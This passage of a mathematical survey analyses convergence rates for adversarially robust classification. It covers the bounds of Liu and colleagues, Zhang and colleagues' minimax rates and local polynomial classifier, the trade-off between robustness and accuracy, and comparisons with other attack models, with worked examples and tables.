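| 10 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.00002 ε |
| 784 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.001 ε |

With $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, halving the first term takes about 8,000 times as many examples. For images of 784 pixels, the term hardly falls as the number of examples grows, even though the target is smooth.

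The theorem also multiplies the first term by $\log n\approx13.8$, which raises it to 4.8 in this example. A constant score of 0 has a hinge loss of 1 under any attack, so the full bound is vacuous at a million examples. The theorem describes how the error falls as the sample grows, but it gives no useful guarantee for a particular network.

### What the term in ε means

Liu and colleagues note that the first term sets the rate as long as $\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $n^{(d+2\beta-1)/(2d+3\beta)}$. In the example this threshold is 1,000. The inputs lie in a cube of side 1, so an attack of radius 1 can reach every point and a larger radius makes no difference. The threshold exceeds 1 for $n>1$, so the effective radius never reaches it.

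The second term also depends on the grid spacing, which is an arbitrary choice in the proof. A spacing of $\varepsilon/n^2$ would reduce the grid error by another factor of $n$ while only doubling the logarithm of the grid's size. The exponent on the second term therefore does not measure how much harder an attack makes learning.

The attack affects the benchmark much more. In the two-point example, an attack of radius 0.6 raises the lowest possible hinge risk from 0 to 0.8.

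### The same network without an attack

Suppose we train a network to withstand attacks and then use it on clean inputs. Its ordinary surrogate risk is at most its risk under attack, which the theorem compares with the best function in $\mathcal H$ under attack. To compare it with the best function without an attack, let $g$ be the function in $\mathcal H$ with the lowest ordinary surrogate risk. The two-sided Lipschitz bound gives

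$$R_\phi(\hat f)\ \le\ R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)\ \le\ R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(g)+\mathcal E\ \le\ R_\phi(g)+\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\,\mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\varepsilon+\mathcal E.$$

The ordinary excess risk is therefore at most of order $n^{-\beta/(2d+3\beta)}+\varepsilon$. The new term $\varepsilon$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, because training minimised the risk under attack, while the excess risk is measured against a function chosen for clean inputs. In the example, the bound changes from $0.35+0.00035\,\varepsilon$ to $0.35+\varepsilon$, again ignoring constants.

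The step uses the Lipschitz constant of $g$, which is much smaller than $K$. For $\beta=1$ this constant is at most 1. For $\beta>1$ it can be larger in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because an attack changes all the coordinates at once and the effects of up to $d$ partial derivatives add up. This introduces a factor of at most $d$, which Liu and colleagues omit in the preprint's proof. The factor does not affect the rate for fixed $d$, but it could be large for images. With the ρ-margin loss, the term also contains the factor $1/\rho$.

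Liu and colleagues also consider a stronger adversary, who can shift the data distribution by up to $\varepsilon$ in 1-Wasserstein distance. The proof must then account for the steepest slope of the trained network, which adds a term of order $K\varepsilon$, or about $350\,\varepsilon$ in the example. This term grows with the sample size because $K$ does.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues argued that the additive $\varepsilon$ shows that robustness can hurt accuracy. They dropped this claim from the published version, where they instead note that a complete analysis needs lower bounds. The change was right, because an upper bound can grow with $\varepsilon$ even when the ordinary risk does not.

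Suppose half the inputs are at 0 with label $-1$, half are at 1 with label $+1$, and the attack radius is 0.1. The score $x-0.5$ classifies every input correctly with or without an attack, so requiring robustness does not raise the lowest achievable error.

Now suppose that 10% of the inputs are at 0.5 with label $+1$. The other 90% have label $-1$ and lie evenly over the intervals from 0 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 1. Without an attack, a classifier can label every input correctly. With the same attack radius of 0.1, a classifier must predict $+1$ from 0.4 to 0.6 to protect the inputs at 0.5. The adversary can then move every input labelled $-1$ between 0.3 and 0.7 into that interval, which causes errors on 30% of the data. The best classifier under attack predicts $-1$ everywhere. Its error is 10% with or without the attack, so robustness here reduces accuracy on unattacked data by ten percentage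 points.

The same upper bound applies to both examples, so it cannot distinguish them. To prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, one must show that every learner with a low risk under attack has a higher ordinary risk on some distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove such a conflict between the best possible rates for the two risks, for a range of attack radii.

### From surrogate risk to errors under attack

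To turn the theorem on the surrogate loss into a bound on errors, Liu and colleagues compare the conditional risks at an input with label probability $\eta$. They use a result from Meunier and colleagues' *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that the lowest conditional risk at a single input is the same with and without an attack, because a constant function can attain it.

If the classifier predicts the same label throughout the attack set, an attack does not change its prediction, so the conversion for data without an attack applies. Liu and colleagues assume that this conversion is linear, as it is for the hinge and ρ-margin losses.

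If the classifier predicts both labels somewhere in the attack set, an attack succeeds whichever label the input has. The conditional error is 1, which exceeds its minimum by $1-\min(\eta,1-\eta)$. Neither label has a positive adversarial margin, so the conditional surrogate risk is at least $\phi(0)$. The conversion therefore works with a constant $a>0$ if

$$\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta)\ \ge\ a\,\bigl(1-\min(\eta,1-\eta)\bigr).$$

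Liu and colleagues require this inequality only when $|\eta-1/2|>c$ for some $c>0$, and then assume that every input meets this condition. They note that the hinge loss satisfies their assumptions but do not show the calculation, and they do not check the ρ-margin loss. For the hinge loss, $\phi(0)=1$ and $C^*_\phi(\eta)=1-|2\eta-1|$, so the left side of the inequality is $|2\eta-1|$. For the ρ-margin loss, $\phi_\rho(0)=1$ and $C^*_{\phi_\rho}(\eta)=\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, so the left side is $1-\min(\eta,1-\eta)$.

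| Label probability $\eta$ | Excess error | Left side, hinge | Left side, ρ-margin | Largest $a$, hinge | Largest $a$, ρ-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the hinge loss, the inequality requires label probabilities bounded away from 1/2. If they all differ from 1/2 by at least $c$, it holds with $a=4c/(1+2c)$, which goes to zero with $c$. The reciprocal $1/a$ is the constant in Zhong's bound for the hinge loss when the limit on the bias is at least 1. For the ρ-margin loss, the inequality holds with $a=1$ at every label probability.

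Averaging over the inputs gives

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-R^*\ \le\ \frac1a\,\bigl(R_{\phi,\varepsilon}(\hat f)-R^*_\phi\bigr),$$

where $R^*_\phi$ is the lowest surrogate risk of any function without an attack. Liu and colleagues also assume that $\mathcal H$ attains this value, meaning that its lowest ordinary surrogate risk is $R^*_\phi$. The function $g$ from the ordinary-risk argument then has risk $R^*_\phi$, and the same steps give

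$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-R^*\ \lesssim\ n^{-\beta/(2d+3\beta)}+\varepsilon.$$

The paper states this bound for the excess over the adversarial Bayes risk $R^*_\varepsilon$, but its proof gives the stronger version above, which bounds the excess over the ordinary Bayes risk.

The condition on $\eta$ concerns the labels before the attack. An attack can still bring classes together, as in the two-point example, so the additive $\varepsilon$ has to allow for this.

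Bounding the network's ordinary classification error requires only the first case of the argument. The bound is again of order $n^{-\beta/(2d+3\beta)}+\varepsilon$, and label probabilities near 1/2 do not weaken it, even for the hinge loss.

### A smooth optimum needs a gap between the classes

The assumption that $\mathcal H$ attains the lowest surrogate risk looks mild but restricts the data severely. Let $A_+$ contain the inputs where the label $+1$ is more likely, and $A_-$ those where $-1$ is more likely. If no label probability is exactly 1/2, a function in $\mathcal H$ with the lowest hinge risk must equal 1 on $A_+$ and $-1$ on $A_-$, apart from a set of probability zero. Its value changes by 2 between the two regions, so any two of these inputs $x_+\in A_+$ and $x_-\in A_-$ satisfy

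$$\|x_+-x_-\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\mathrm{Lip}(f)}.$$

For the ρ-margin loss, an optimal score is at least $\rho$ on $A_+$ and at most $-\rho$ on $A_-$, so the gap between the two sets must be at least $2\rho/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$.

This excludes most standard models of noisy data. If $\eta$ varies continuously, inputs occur throughout the cube, and each label is more likely somewhere, then $A_+$ and $A_-$ come arbitrarily close to each other, and no Lipschitz function attains the lowest hinge or ρ-margin risk. With the ρ-margin loss, the conversion doesn't require label probabilities to stay away from 1/2, but it still requires a region without data between the classes.

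The limits in the definition of $\mathcal H$ restrict the corollary further. For $\beta=1$ every function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the hinge loss requires a gap of 2, which does not fit into a cube of side 1. The corollary then covers only data for which the same label is more likely everywhere. For $\beta=2$ and $d=10$ the required gap is still at least 0.89, because a function in $\mathcal H$ has slope zero wherever it equals $-1$ or $1$, and its slope along a straight path changes at a rate of at most $d$ if no coordinate moves faster than 1. Larger limits on the functions and their derivatives would allow smaller gaps and change only the constants in the theorem.

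### When the additive ε is too pessimistic

The gap also makes the classifier robust to small attacks. Suppose $f$ attains the lowest hinge risk with a Lipschitz constant of 5, so that the gap is at least 0.4. An attack of radius 0.1 changes a score by at most $5\times0.1=0.5$, so scores of 1 and $-1$ keep their signs. The sign of $f$ therefore has the same error with and without the attack, and $R^*_\varepsilon=R^*$. The same is true for every radius below 0.2. However, the bound still adds 0.5 to the surrogate risk at radius 0.1.

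An attack whose radius is less than half the gap between two regions leaves the lowest achievable classification error unchanged, because a classifier can predict the label of the nearer region. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives a closely related theorem for classes without label noise. If the classes lie at least $2r$ apart, some function with a local Lipschitz constant of $1/r$ yields a classifier that makes no errors under attacks of radius $r$.

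We can also remove the additive $\varepsilon$ from the bound for the trained network, although Liu and colleagues do not take this step. Let the gap be $G$, and let $2\varepsilon<G$. Some smooth function $h$ equals 1 within distance $\varepsilon$ of $A_+$ and $-1$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $A_-$. An attack cannot change its score at any input, so its hinge risk under attack is exactly $R^*_\phi$. If we use $h$ in place of $f^*$ in the proof of the theorem, the comparison with $R^*_\phi$ costs nothing extra. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $G$ this gives

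$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)-R^*\ \lesssim\ n^{-\beta/(2d+3\beta)}.$$

The derivatives of $h$ may be too large for it to belong to $\mathcal H$, but multiplying $h$ by a small enough constant brings it into the class. A network can approximate this scaled function and then divide its output by the same constant. The constant in the rate grows as $2\varepsilon$ approaches $G$, because $h$ must change from $-1$ to $1$ over a distance of $G-2\varepsilon$. The same argument works for the ρ-margin loss with $\rho\le1$.

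Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds half the gap, the adversary may be able to move inputs from both regions to the same point. The lowest achievable error can then rise, and the bound may need a term that does not shrink as the sample grows.

### Squared loss and the cost of the Lipschitz limit

For regression with squared loss, Liu and colleagues obtain the faster rate $n^{-2\beta/(2d+5\beta)}$ for sufficiently small attacks. Without an attack, the excess squared loss of an approximating network is its mean squared distance from the true function, so the approximation error is squared in the bound. To use this fact, the proof replaces the risk under attack with the ordinary risk, which adds a term of order $K\varepsilon$. With $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and a million examples, the bound is about $0.16+160\,\varepsilon$, so it keeps the faster rate only if $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.001.

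The Lipschitz limit seems to account for much of the slow rate, judging by the exponents without an attack. Liu and colleagues compare their result with earlier bounds for squared loss.

| Networks | Attack | Rate | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lipschitz limit | None | $n^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ | 0.02 |
| Lipschitz limit | None | $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta+1)}$ | 0.16 |
| Lipschitz limit | Very small | $n^{-2\beta/(2d+5\beta)}$ | 0.16 |

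At $\beta=2$ the last two exponents are equal in every dimension. The limit may be stricter than the proof for Lipschitz losses requires. With a grid spacing of $\varepsilon/(nK)$, $K$ would enter the generalisation gap only through a logarithm, so the learner could use much steeper networks with little increase in that gap. Whether this improves the rate depends on how many weights such networks need to approximate a smooth function.

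Liu and colleagues do not know whether their rates are the best possible. Their only lower bound for the general case is the rate without an attack, $n^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, which they call trivial. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) derives the best possible rates for regression under attack, but it is still not known whether adversarial training attains them.

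## How the attack radius enters the best possible rate

Zhang and colleagues find the minimax rate for classification error under Euclidean attacks, which is the smallest excess risk that any learner can guarantee for every distribution in a class, up to constant factors. Excess risk here is the error under attack minus the ordinary Bayes risk $R^*$, and the learner may use any classifier. The minimax rate determines whether the attack makes an additive ε in an upper bound necessary or a better proof could remove it.

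### Excess risk and the decision boundary

An attack can change a prediction only if the classifier gives both labels to points within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of drawing such an input the boundary susceptibility probability, written here as $\mathrm{BSP}_\varepsilon(f)$. For every classifier and every distribution,

$$\tfrac12\bigl\{R(f)-R^*+\mathrm{BSP}_\varepsilon(f)\bigr\}\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*\ \le\ R(f)-R^*+\mathrm{BSP}_\varepsilon(f).$$

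To prove this, fix an input $x$ and let $\Delta=|\eta(x)-1/2|$, so that the lowest possible error at $x$ is $1/2-\Delta$. If the classifier gives one label throughout the attack set, the attack changes nothing, and the upper bound holds with equality at $x$. If it gives both labels, an attack succeeds whatever the label of $x$, so the error is 1 and the excess is $1/2+\Delta$. The sum in the bounds is then 1 if the classifier predicts the more likely label at $x$ itself, and $1+2\Delta$ if it does not. Since $\Delta\le1/2$, the excess is at most 1, and it equals half of $1+2\Delta$, so it lies between half the sum and the sum. Averaging over the inputs gives both inequalities.

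The exact formula for $R_\varepsilon(f)$ counts only the susceptible inputs that the classifier gets right. The BSP also counts those it gets wrong. This loses a factor of at most two, but the BSP then depends only on where the boundary lies and how densely inputs fall near it, not on the labels. For uniform inputs on the unit square, a straight boundary parallel to one side has a BSP of $2\varepsilon$. Ten such boundaries, spaced well apart, have a BSP of $20\varepsilon$.

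### The assumptions

Both the original and the attacked inputs lie in the cube $[0,1]^d$. In the simplest case, $\eta$ is equally smooth in all directions, and Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions.

- The label probability $\eta$ has smoothness $\beta$. For $\beta\le1$ this means that $|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|^\beta$ for some constant $L$.
- The margin exponent is $\alpha$, so the probability that $|\eta(x)-1/2|\le t$ is at most $Ct^\alpha$ for every $t>0$.
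- The inputs have a density on the cube that stays between two positive constants.

The label probability can therefore pass continuously through 1/2, with plenty of data on both sides. The classification bound of Liu and colleagues does not cover this case.

The exponents must also satisfy $\alpha\beta\le d$ and $\alpha\min(1,\beta)\le1$. The second condition excludes only the easy case in which the same label is more likely everywhere, so that a constant classifier is optimal at every attack radius. If $\eta$ crosses 1/2 inside the cube, a band of width $t$ around the crossing has probability at least of order $t$, and within it $\eta$ differs from 1/2 by at most order $t^{\min(1,\beta)}$. When $\alpha\min(1,\beta)>1$, this violates the margin assumption for small $t$, so $\eta$ cannot cross 1/2.

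### The rate for equal smoothness

Under these assumptions, the minimax excess risk is of order

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\psi(\varepsilon),\qquad
\psi(\varepsilon)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{if }\alpha\beta<1,\\ \varepsilon\log(e/\varepsilon) & \text{if }\alpha\beta=1\text{ and }\beta>1,\\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the classical rate without an attack, which Audibert and Tsybakov proved in 2007. The second term does not depend on the sample size.

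When $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $d=2$, the first term is $n^{-0.375}$ and the second is $\varepsilon^{0.75}$. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, both are about 0.03, ignoring constants.

| Attack radius ε | Attack term | Sample size at which both terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 100 |

Beyond the sample size in the last column, more data can at most halve the total.

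For $\alpha\beta<1$, the two terms are equal at a radius of order $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}$. With the same $\beta$ and $n=10{,}000$, this radius rises from 0.01 in two dimensions to 0.22 in ten, because the sampling error grows quickly with the dimension and the attack term does not. The rates omit constants that depend on $d$, so these numbers show only how the terms scale.

Smoother label probabilities reduce both terms at first, as the exponents for $\alpha=0.5$ and $d=2$ show.

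| Smoothness β | Exponent of $1/n$ | Exponent of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, with a logarithm |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1 |

The exponent of $\varepsilon$ never exceeds 1, because even one flat boundary across the cube leaves a fraction of order $\varepsilon$ of the inputs vulnerable to attack.

### Erase a region or keep it

The lower bound comes from distributions in which the less common label is more likely only on narrow strips. Suppose $\eta$ lies above 1/2 except on a strip of width $h$, where smoothness allows it to fall below 1/2 by at most about $h^\beta$. A classifier that predicts $+1$ everywhere chooses the less likely label on the strip, which adds about $h^\beta\times h=h^{\beta+1}$ to the ordinary excess risk. Predicting $-1$ on the strip avoids this, but it makes inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the strip's edges susceptible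 to attack, which adds a term of order $\varepsilon$ to the adversarial risk.

Consider an interval that crosses the strip and extends a little beyond it on both sides. If the prediction is constant on the interval, it is wrong either on the strip or next to it. If the prediction changes within the interval, the points near that change are susceptible to attack. Every classifier therefore incurs a loss of at least a constant times the smaller of $h^{\beta+1}$ and $\varepsilon$.

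The two costs are equal at $h=\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$. The margin assumption limits the number $M$ of such strips, because $\eta$ is within about $h^\beta$ of 1/2 on all of them. Their total width $Mh$ can thus be at most of order $h^{\alpha\beta}$, which allows about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ strips. The total cost is

$$M\varepsilon\ \approx\ \varepsilon\,h^{\alpha\beta-1}=\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

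In the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, there are about three strips, each 0.1 wide. Each strip adds about 0.01, which gives the attack term of 0.03.

When $\alpha\beta=1$ and $\beta>1$, Zhang and colleagues instead use strips whose widths halve repeatedly, down to $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$. There are about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ strips, and each contributes about $\varepsilon$ to the lower bound, which produces the logarithm. In the remaining cases, a single strip or crossing gives a lower bound of order $\varepsilon$.

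None of this involves the training sample, so the increase in risk remains even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly. In the worst case over the class, $R^*_\varepsilon-R^*$ is of order $\psi(\varepsilon)$. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the minimax rate measured against the adversarial Bayes risk.

The fractional power of $\varepsilon$ is also a worst case over the distributions in the class. If the optimal boundary without an attack is a single smooth surface, the Bayes classifier has a BSP of order $\varepsilon$, so $R^*_\varepsilon-R^*$ is at most of order $\varepsilon$ even when $\alpha\beta<1$.

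### A local polynomial rule attains the rate

The classifier that attains the rate is a local polynomial rule, not a network trained with the hinge loss. It divides the cube into cells whose side length is the bandwidth $h$. In each cell it codes the labels as 1 and 0, fits a polynomial to them by least squares, and predicts $+1$ where the polynomial is at least 1/2.

An estimate of $\eta$ that is off by $t$ gives the wrong prediction only where $|\eta-1/2|\le t$. These inputs have probability of order $t^\alpha$ and each adds at most $2t$ to the excess risk, so the ordinary excess risk is of order $t^{1+\alpha}$. The error $t$ consists of the polynomial's approximation error, about $h^\beta$, and the error from noise in the roughly $nh^d$ labels in a cell, about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$.

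The BSP needs a separate argument. For $\beta\le1$, if the noise is no larger than $h^\beta$, the classifier's boundary passes almost only through cells where $\eta$ comes within about $h^\beta$ of 1/2. These have a total probability of order $h^{\alpha\beta}$, so there are about $h^{\alpha\beta-d}$ of them. In each cell, the points within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary fill a volume of order $\varepsilon h^{d-1}$. The BSP is therefore of order $\varepsilon h^{\alpha\beta-1}$, which falls as the cells grow. Balancing it against the approximation error gives the bandwidth

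$$h\approx\max\bigl(n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},\ \varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}\bigr).$$

In the example both values are 0.1, so the rule uses 100 cells with about 100 examples in each. At $\varepsilon=0.04$ it would use 25 larger cells, which smooth away strips too narrow to be worth keeping.

Regression under attack needs much less smoothing than classification. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the bandwidth in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* has a term of order $\varepsilon$, or 0.01 here instead of 0.1. Peng and Yang (2024) show in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* that the best rate for the largest error over all inputs is the ordinary rate plus the most that a function in the class can change within the attack radius, which is of order $\varepsilon$ for Lipschitz functions. A small shift of the input changes a regression estimate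 only slightly, but it can reverse a classification.

### Unequal smoothness and unknown smoothness

Zhang and colleagues also let $\eta$ have a different smoothness $\beta_j$ in each coordinate. The harmonic mean of the $\beta_j$ then replaces $\beta$ in the first term of the rate. The smallest $\beta_j$ replaces it in the attack term, because the strips in the lower bound can run across the roughest direction and the adversary can push inputs in that direction.

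Suppose the smoothness in the example is 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. The harmonic mean of the two is 1.5, and the first term falls from 0.032 to 0.016, while the attack term stays at 0.032. The best cells are about 0.1 by 0.46, longer in the smoother direction.

These bandwidths depend on exponents that a learner does not know. The adaptive version of the classifier sets aside about $n/\log n$ examples, fits one classifier to the rest for each combination of side lengths that are powers of 1/2 and at least $\varepsilon$, and picks the one with the fewest errors under attack on the examples it set aside. The learner still has to know the attack radius and an upper limit on the smoothness. Choosing among the candidates adds

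$$\Bigl(\frac{\log n\,\log\log n}{n}\Bigr)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$$

to the excess risk. If $\alpha$ times the harmonic mean is less than $d$, this term shrinks faster than the first term of the rate, so adaptation does not change the rate. The corresponding method for regression loses a logarithmic factor. In the example with equal smoothness, the extra term is about 0.024 at $n=10{,}000$, not far below 0.032, so its advantage appears only in larger samples.

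### The trade-off with ordinary accuracy

Wide cells reduce the BSP but raise the ordinary error. To measure this conflict, Zhang and colleagues require the expected ordinary excess risk to be at most $\tau$ for every distribution in the class, and find the lowest excess risk under attack that a learner can then guarantee. For $\beta\le1$ and $\alpha\beta<1$, with equal smoothness, the attack term becomes

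$$\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\alpha\beta} & \text{if }\tau\le\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)},\\ \varepsilon\,\tau^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))} & \text{if }\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)}<\tau\le\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)},\\ \varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)} & \text{if }\tau\text{ is larger.}\end{cases}$$

The budget $\tau$ must be at least a constant times $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}$, since no learner can guarantee less. This formula follows from the strips, because erasing all the strips of width $h$ uses about $h^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ of the budget. A learner with budget $\tau$ must therefore keep most strips of width about $\tau^{1/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$, and narrower strips are more numerous. The table continues the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

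| Budget τ | Width of strips to keep | Number of strips | Attack term | Sample size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 215,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100,000,000 |

With 100 million examples, a learner can reduce its ordinary excess risk to about 0.001, but its excess risk under attack is then about 0.1. A learner who ignores the finer strips has an excess risk of about 0.03 both ordinarily and under attack. Budgets below 0.001 do not make the attack term any worse. The optimal prediction can change within $\varepsilon$ of an input only if $\eta$ is within about $\varepsilon^\beta$ of 1/2 there, and the margin assumption limits the probability of such inputs to order $\varepsilon^{\alpha\beta}$, which is 0.1 here.

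No single method can therefore achieve both the best ordinary rate and the best rate under attack when the attack radius shrinks with $n$ but stays well above $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}$. The slowdown can be small. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with $d=1$, $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=n^{-1/2}$, requiring the best ordinary rate slows the rate under attack from $n^{-3/8}$ to $n^{-1/3}$. These rates differ by a factor of $n^{1/24}$, which is only about 1.8 when $n$ is one million.

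Simpler boundaries can avoid the conflict. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) give an algorithm that, for a class of bell-shaped input distributions, produces a classifier with ordinary risk close to that of the best linear classifier and BSP of order $\varepsilon$ plus the target accuracy.

### Experiments with the adaptive classifier

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues split the sample at random 11 times, combine the resulting adaptive classifiers by majority vote, and call the result ALPHA. They use attack radii from 0 to 0.08.

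The first simulation used 400 examples with one input coordinate. Choosing the bandwidth based on errors under attack instead of ordinary errors lowered the excess risk under attack, especially at larger radii, and raised the ordinary excess risk only modestly. In a second simulation, $\eta$ was rough in one coordinate and linear in the other. Letting the two bandwidths differ helped at small radii, but the advantage shrank as the radius grew. This fits the theory, in which unequal smoothness improves the sampling term but doesn't change the attack term.

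A test of the trade-off used 3,000 examples and selected, within each ordinary budget, the fitted classifier with the lowest excess risk under attack. As the budget grew from 0.02 to 0.1, this risk stayed nearly constant, then fell, then levelled off, as the formula predicts. The selection relied on the true risks, which a real learner does not know.

They also compared ALPHA with four other methods on records of 569 breast tumours (357 benign and 212 malignant), using three measurements of cell nuclei rescaled to between 0 and 1. The other methods included AP-kNN and Robust 1-NN, two nearest-neighbour methods that modify the training data for robustness, and PGD-AT, which is adversarial training of a network with projected gradient descent. They trained each method for a radius of 0.08 on 80% of the data, with 100 random splits.

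| Method | Mean test error over 17 radii | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| PGD-AT | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| TRADES | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| AP-kNN | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Robust 1-NN | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

A test set has about 114 cases, so ALPHA's advantage over PGD-AT is about half a case per test set. The 100 splits reuse the same 569 tumours, so the standard errors understate the uncertainty about new patients. The results show that a local polynomial rule can compete with adversarially trained networks on three measurements. They do not carry over to images, where dividing the cube into cells is infeasible because even two cells per coordinate would give $2^{784}$ cells for a small image.

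### Other attacks and other benchmarks

The same classifier can have very different excess risks depending on the attack and the benchmark. Let a single input coordinate be uniform between 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)=x$, and let the classifier predict $+1$ above 1/2. Its ordinary error is 0.25, which is the ordinary Bayes risk. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a worst-case adversary raises the error to 0.36, an excess of 0.11 over the ordinary Bayes risk. The excess over the adversarial Bayes risk is zero, because no classifier has an error below 0.36 under this attack. If the adversary must instead move each input 0.1 towards 1/2 without seeing its label, the error is 0.27, an excess of 0.02 over the ordinary Bayes risk.

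The second adversary does less damage because, near the boundary, almost half the labels are the less likely one, and moving those inputs across the boundary corrects the prediction. Each crossing therefore raises the error by only $|2\eta(x)-1|$ on average, whereas a worst-case attack moves only the inputs that it can make the classifier get wrong.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, study attacks of the weaker kind. Their classifier predicts the majority label among the $k$ nearest training examples, and the test inputs move by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction. For $\beta\le1$, the minimax excess over the ordinary Bayes risk is of order

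$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)}.$$

A shift of $\varepsilon$ changes $\eta$ by at most about $\varepsilon^\beta$, so it causes errors mainly where $\eta$ is within that distance of 1/2. This region has probability of order $\varepsilon^{\alpha\beta}$, and each error there adds at most about $\varepsilon^\beta$ to the risk. In the running example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the product of these two quantities is 0.001, compared with 0.03 under worst-case attacks. The perturbation term starts to dominate the sampling error at a radius of about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

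Xing and colleagues also report that an adversarial perturbation changes only the constant in the rate, not its order, when the adversary follows a rule based on the true $\eta$. For a smooth $\eta$ that crosses 1/2 at a steady slope, they find that this adversary increases the error by order $\varepsilon^2$. A worst-case attack increases it by order $\varepsilon$, as in the example with $\eta(x)=x$. They also show that when the perturbation is small, adding random noise to the training inputs brings no improvement, even if the test inputs are perturbed in the same way.

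*Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) keeps the worst-case attack but compares linear classifiers with the best linear classifier under the same attack. That classifier's error rises with $\varepsilon$, but the excess error over it is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ at every attack radius, which matches the best rate without an attack up to the logarithm. The excess does not depend on $\varepsilon$ because, when the weights are scaled so that $\|w\|_*=1$, an attack succeeds exactly when the ordinary margin is at most $\varepsilon$. Changing $\varepsilon$ therefore moves the threshold without making the class of possible error sets more complex, and the VC dimension of that class is at most $4d$ at any radius.

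In the Gaussian result of Dan and colleagues, the attack multiplies the rate instead of adding a term to it, because it reduces the distance $r$ between the class means.

| Work | Attack | Benchmark | Rate | Role of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Worst case | Ordinary Bayes risk | $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ if $\alpha\beta<1$ | Adds a term that more data cannot reduce |
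| Xing and colleagues | Chosen without regard to the fitted classifier | Ordinary Bayes risk | $n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}+\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta\le1$ | Adds a smaller term that more data cannot reduce |
| Dohmatob | Worst case | Best linear classifier under attack | $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ | Changes only the benchmark |
| Dan and colleagues | Worst case, Gaussian classes | Adversarial Bayes risk | $e^{-r^2/8}\,d/n$ | Multiplies the rate by lowering $r$ |

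### Rates for the hinge and ρ-margin losses

Zhang and colleagues state their rate for the 0-1 loss, but it extends to both margin losses if the learner may use any score function. If the local polynomial rule outputs the scores $\rho$ and $-\rho$, its ρ-margin risk under attack equals its classification risk under attack. No score function has a ρ-margin risk below its classification risk, and the lowest ρ-margin risk without an attack is $R^*$, so the minimax excess ρ-margin risk is the same as for the 0-1 loss.

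The hinge loss has the same minimax rate when excess risk is measured against the lowest hinge risk without an attack. For the upper bound, a classifier with scores $1$ and $-1$ has hinge risk $2R_\varepsilon(f)$ under attack, and the lowest ordinary hinge risk is $2R^*$, so the bound doubles. For the lower bound, the excess hinge risk under attack is at least the ordinary excess classification risk, which gives the term in $n$. It is also at least $2(R^*_\varepsilon-R^*)$, because the lowest hinge risk under attack is $2R^*_\varepsilon$, and this gives the term in $\varepsilon$.

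These rates limit what adversarial training can achieve, since the lower bounds apply to every learner, including a network trained with the hinge loss. The lower bounds do not show that such a network attains the rate. The upper bounds of Liu and colleagues do not show this either, because their classification result does not cover these distributions.

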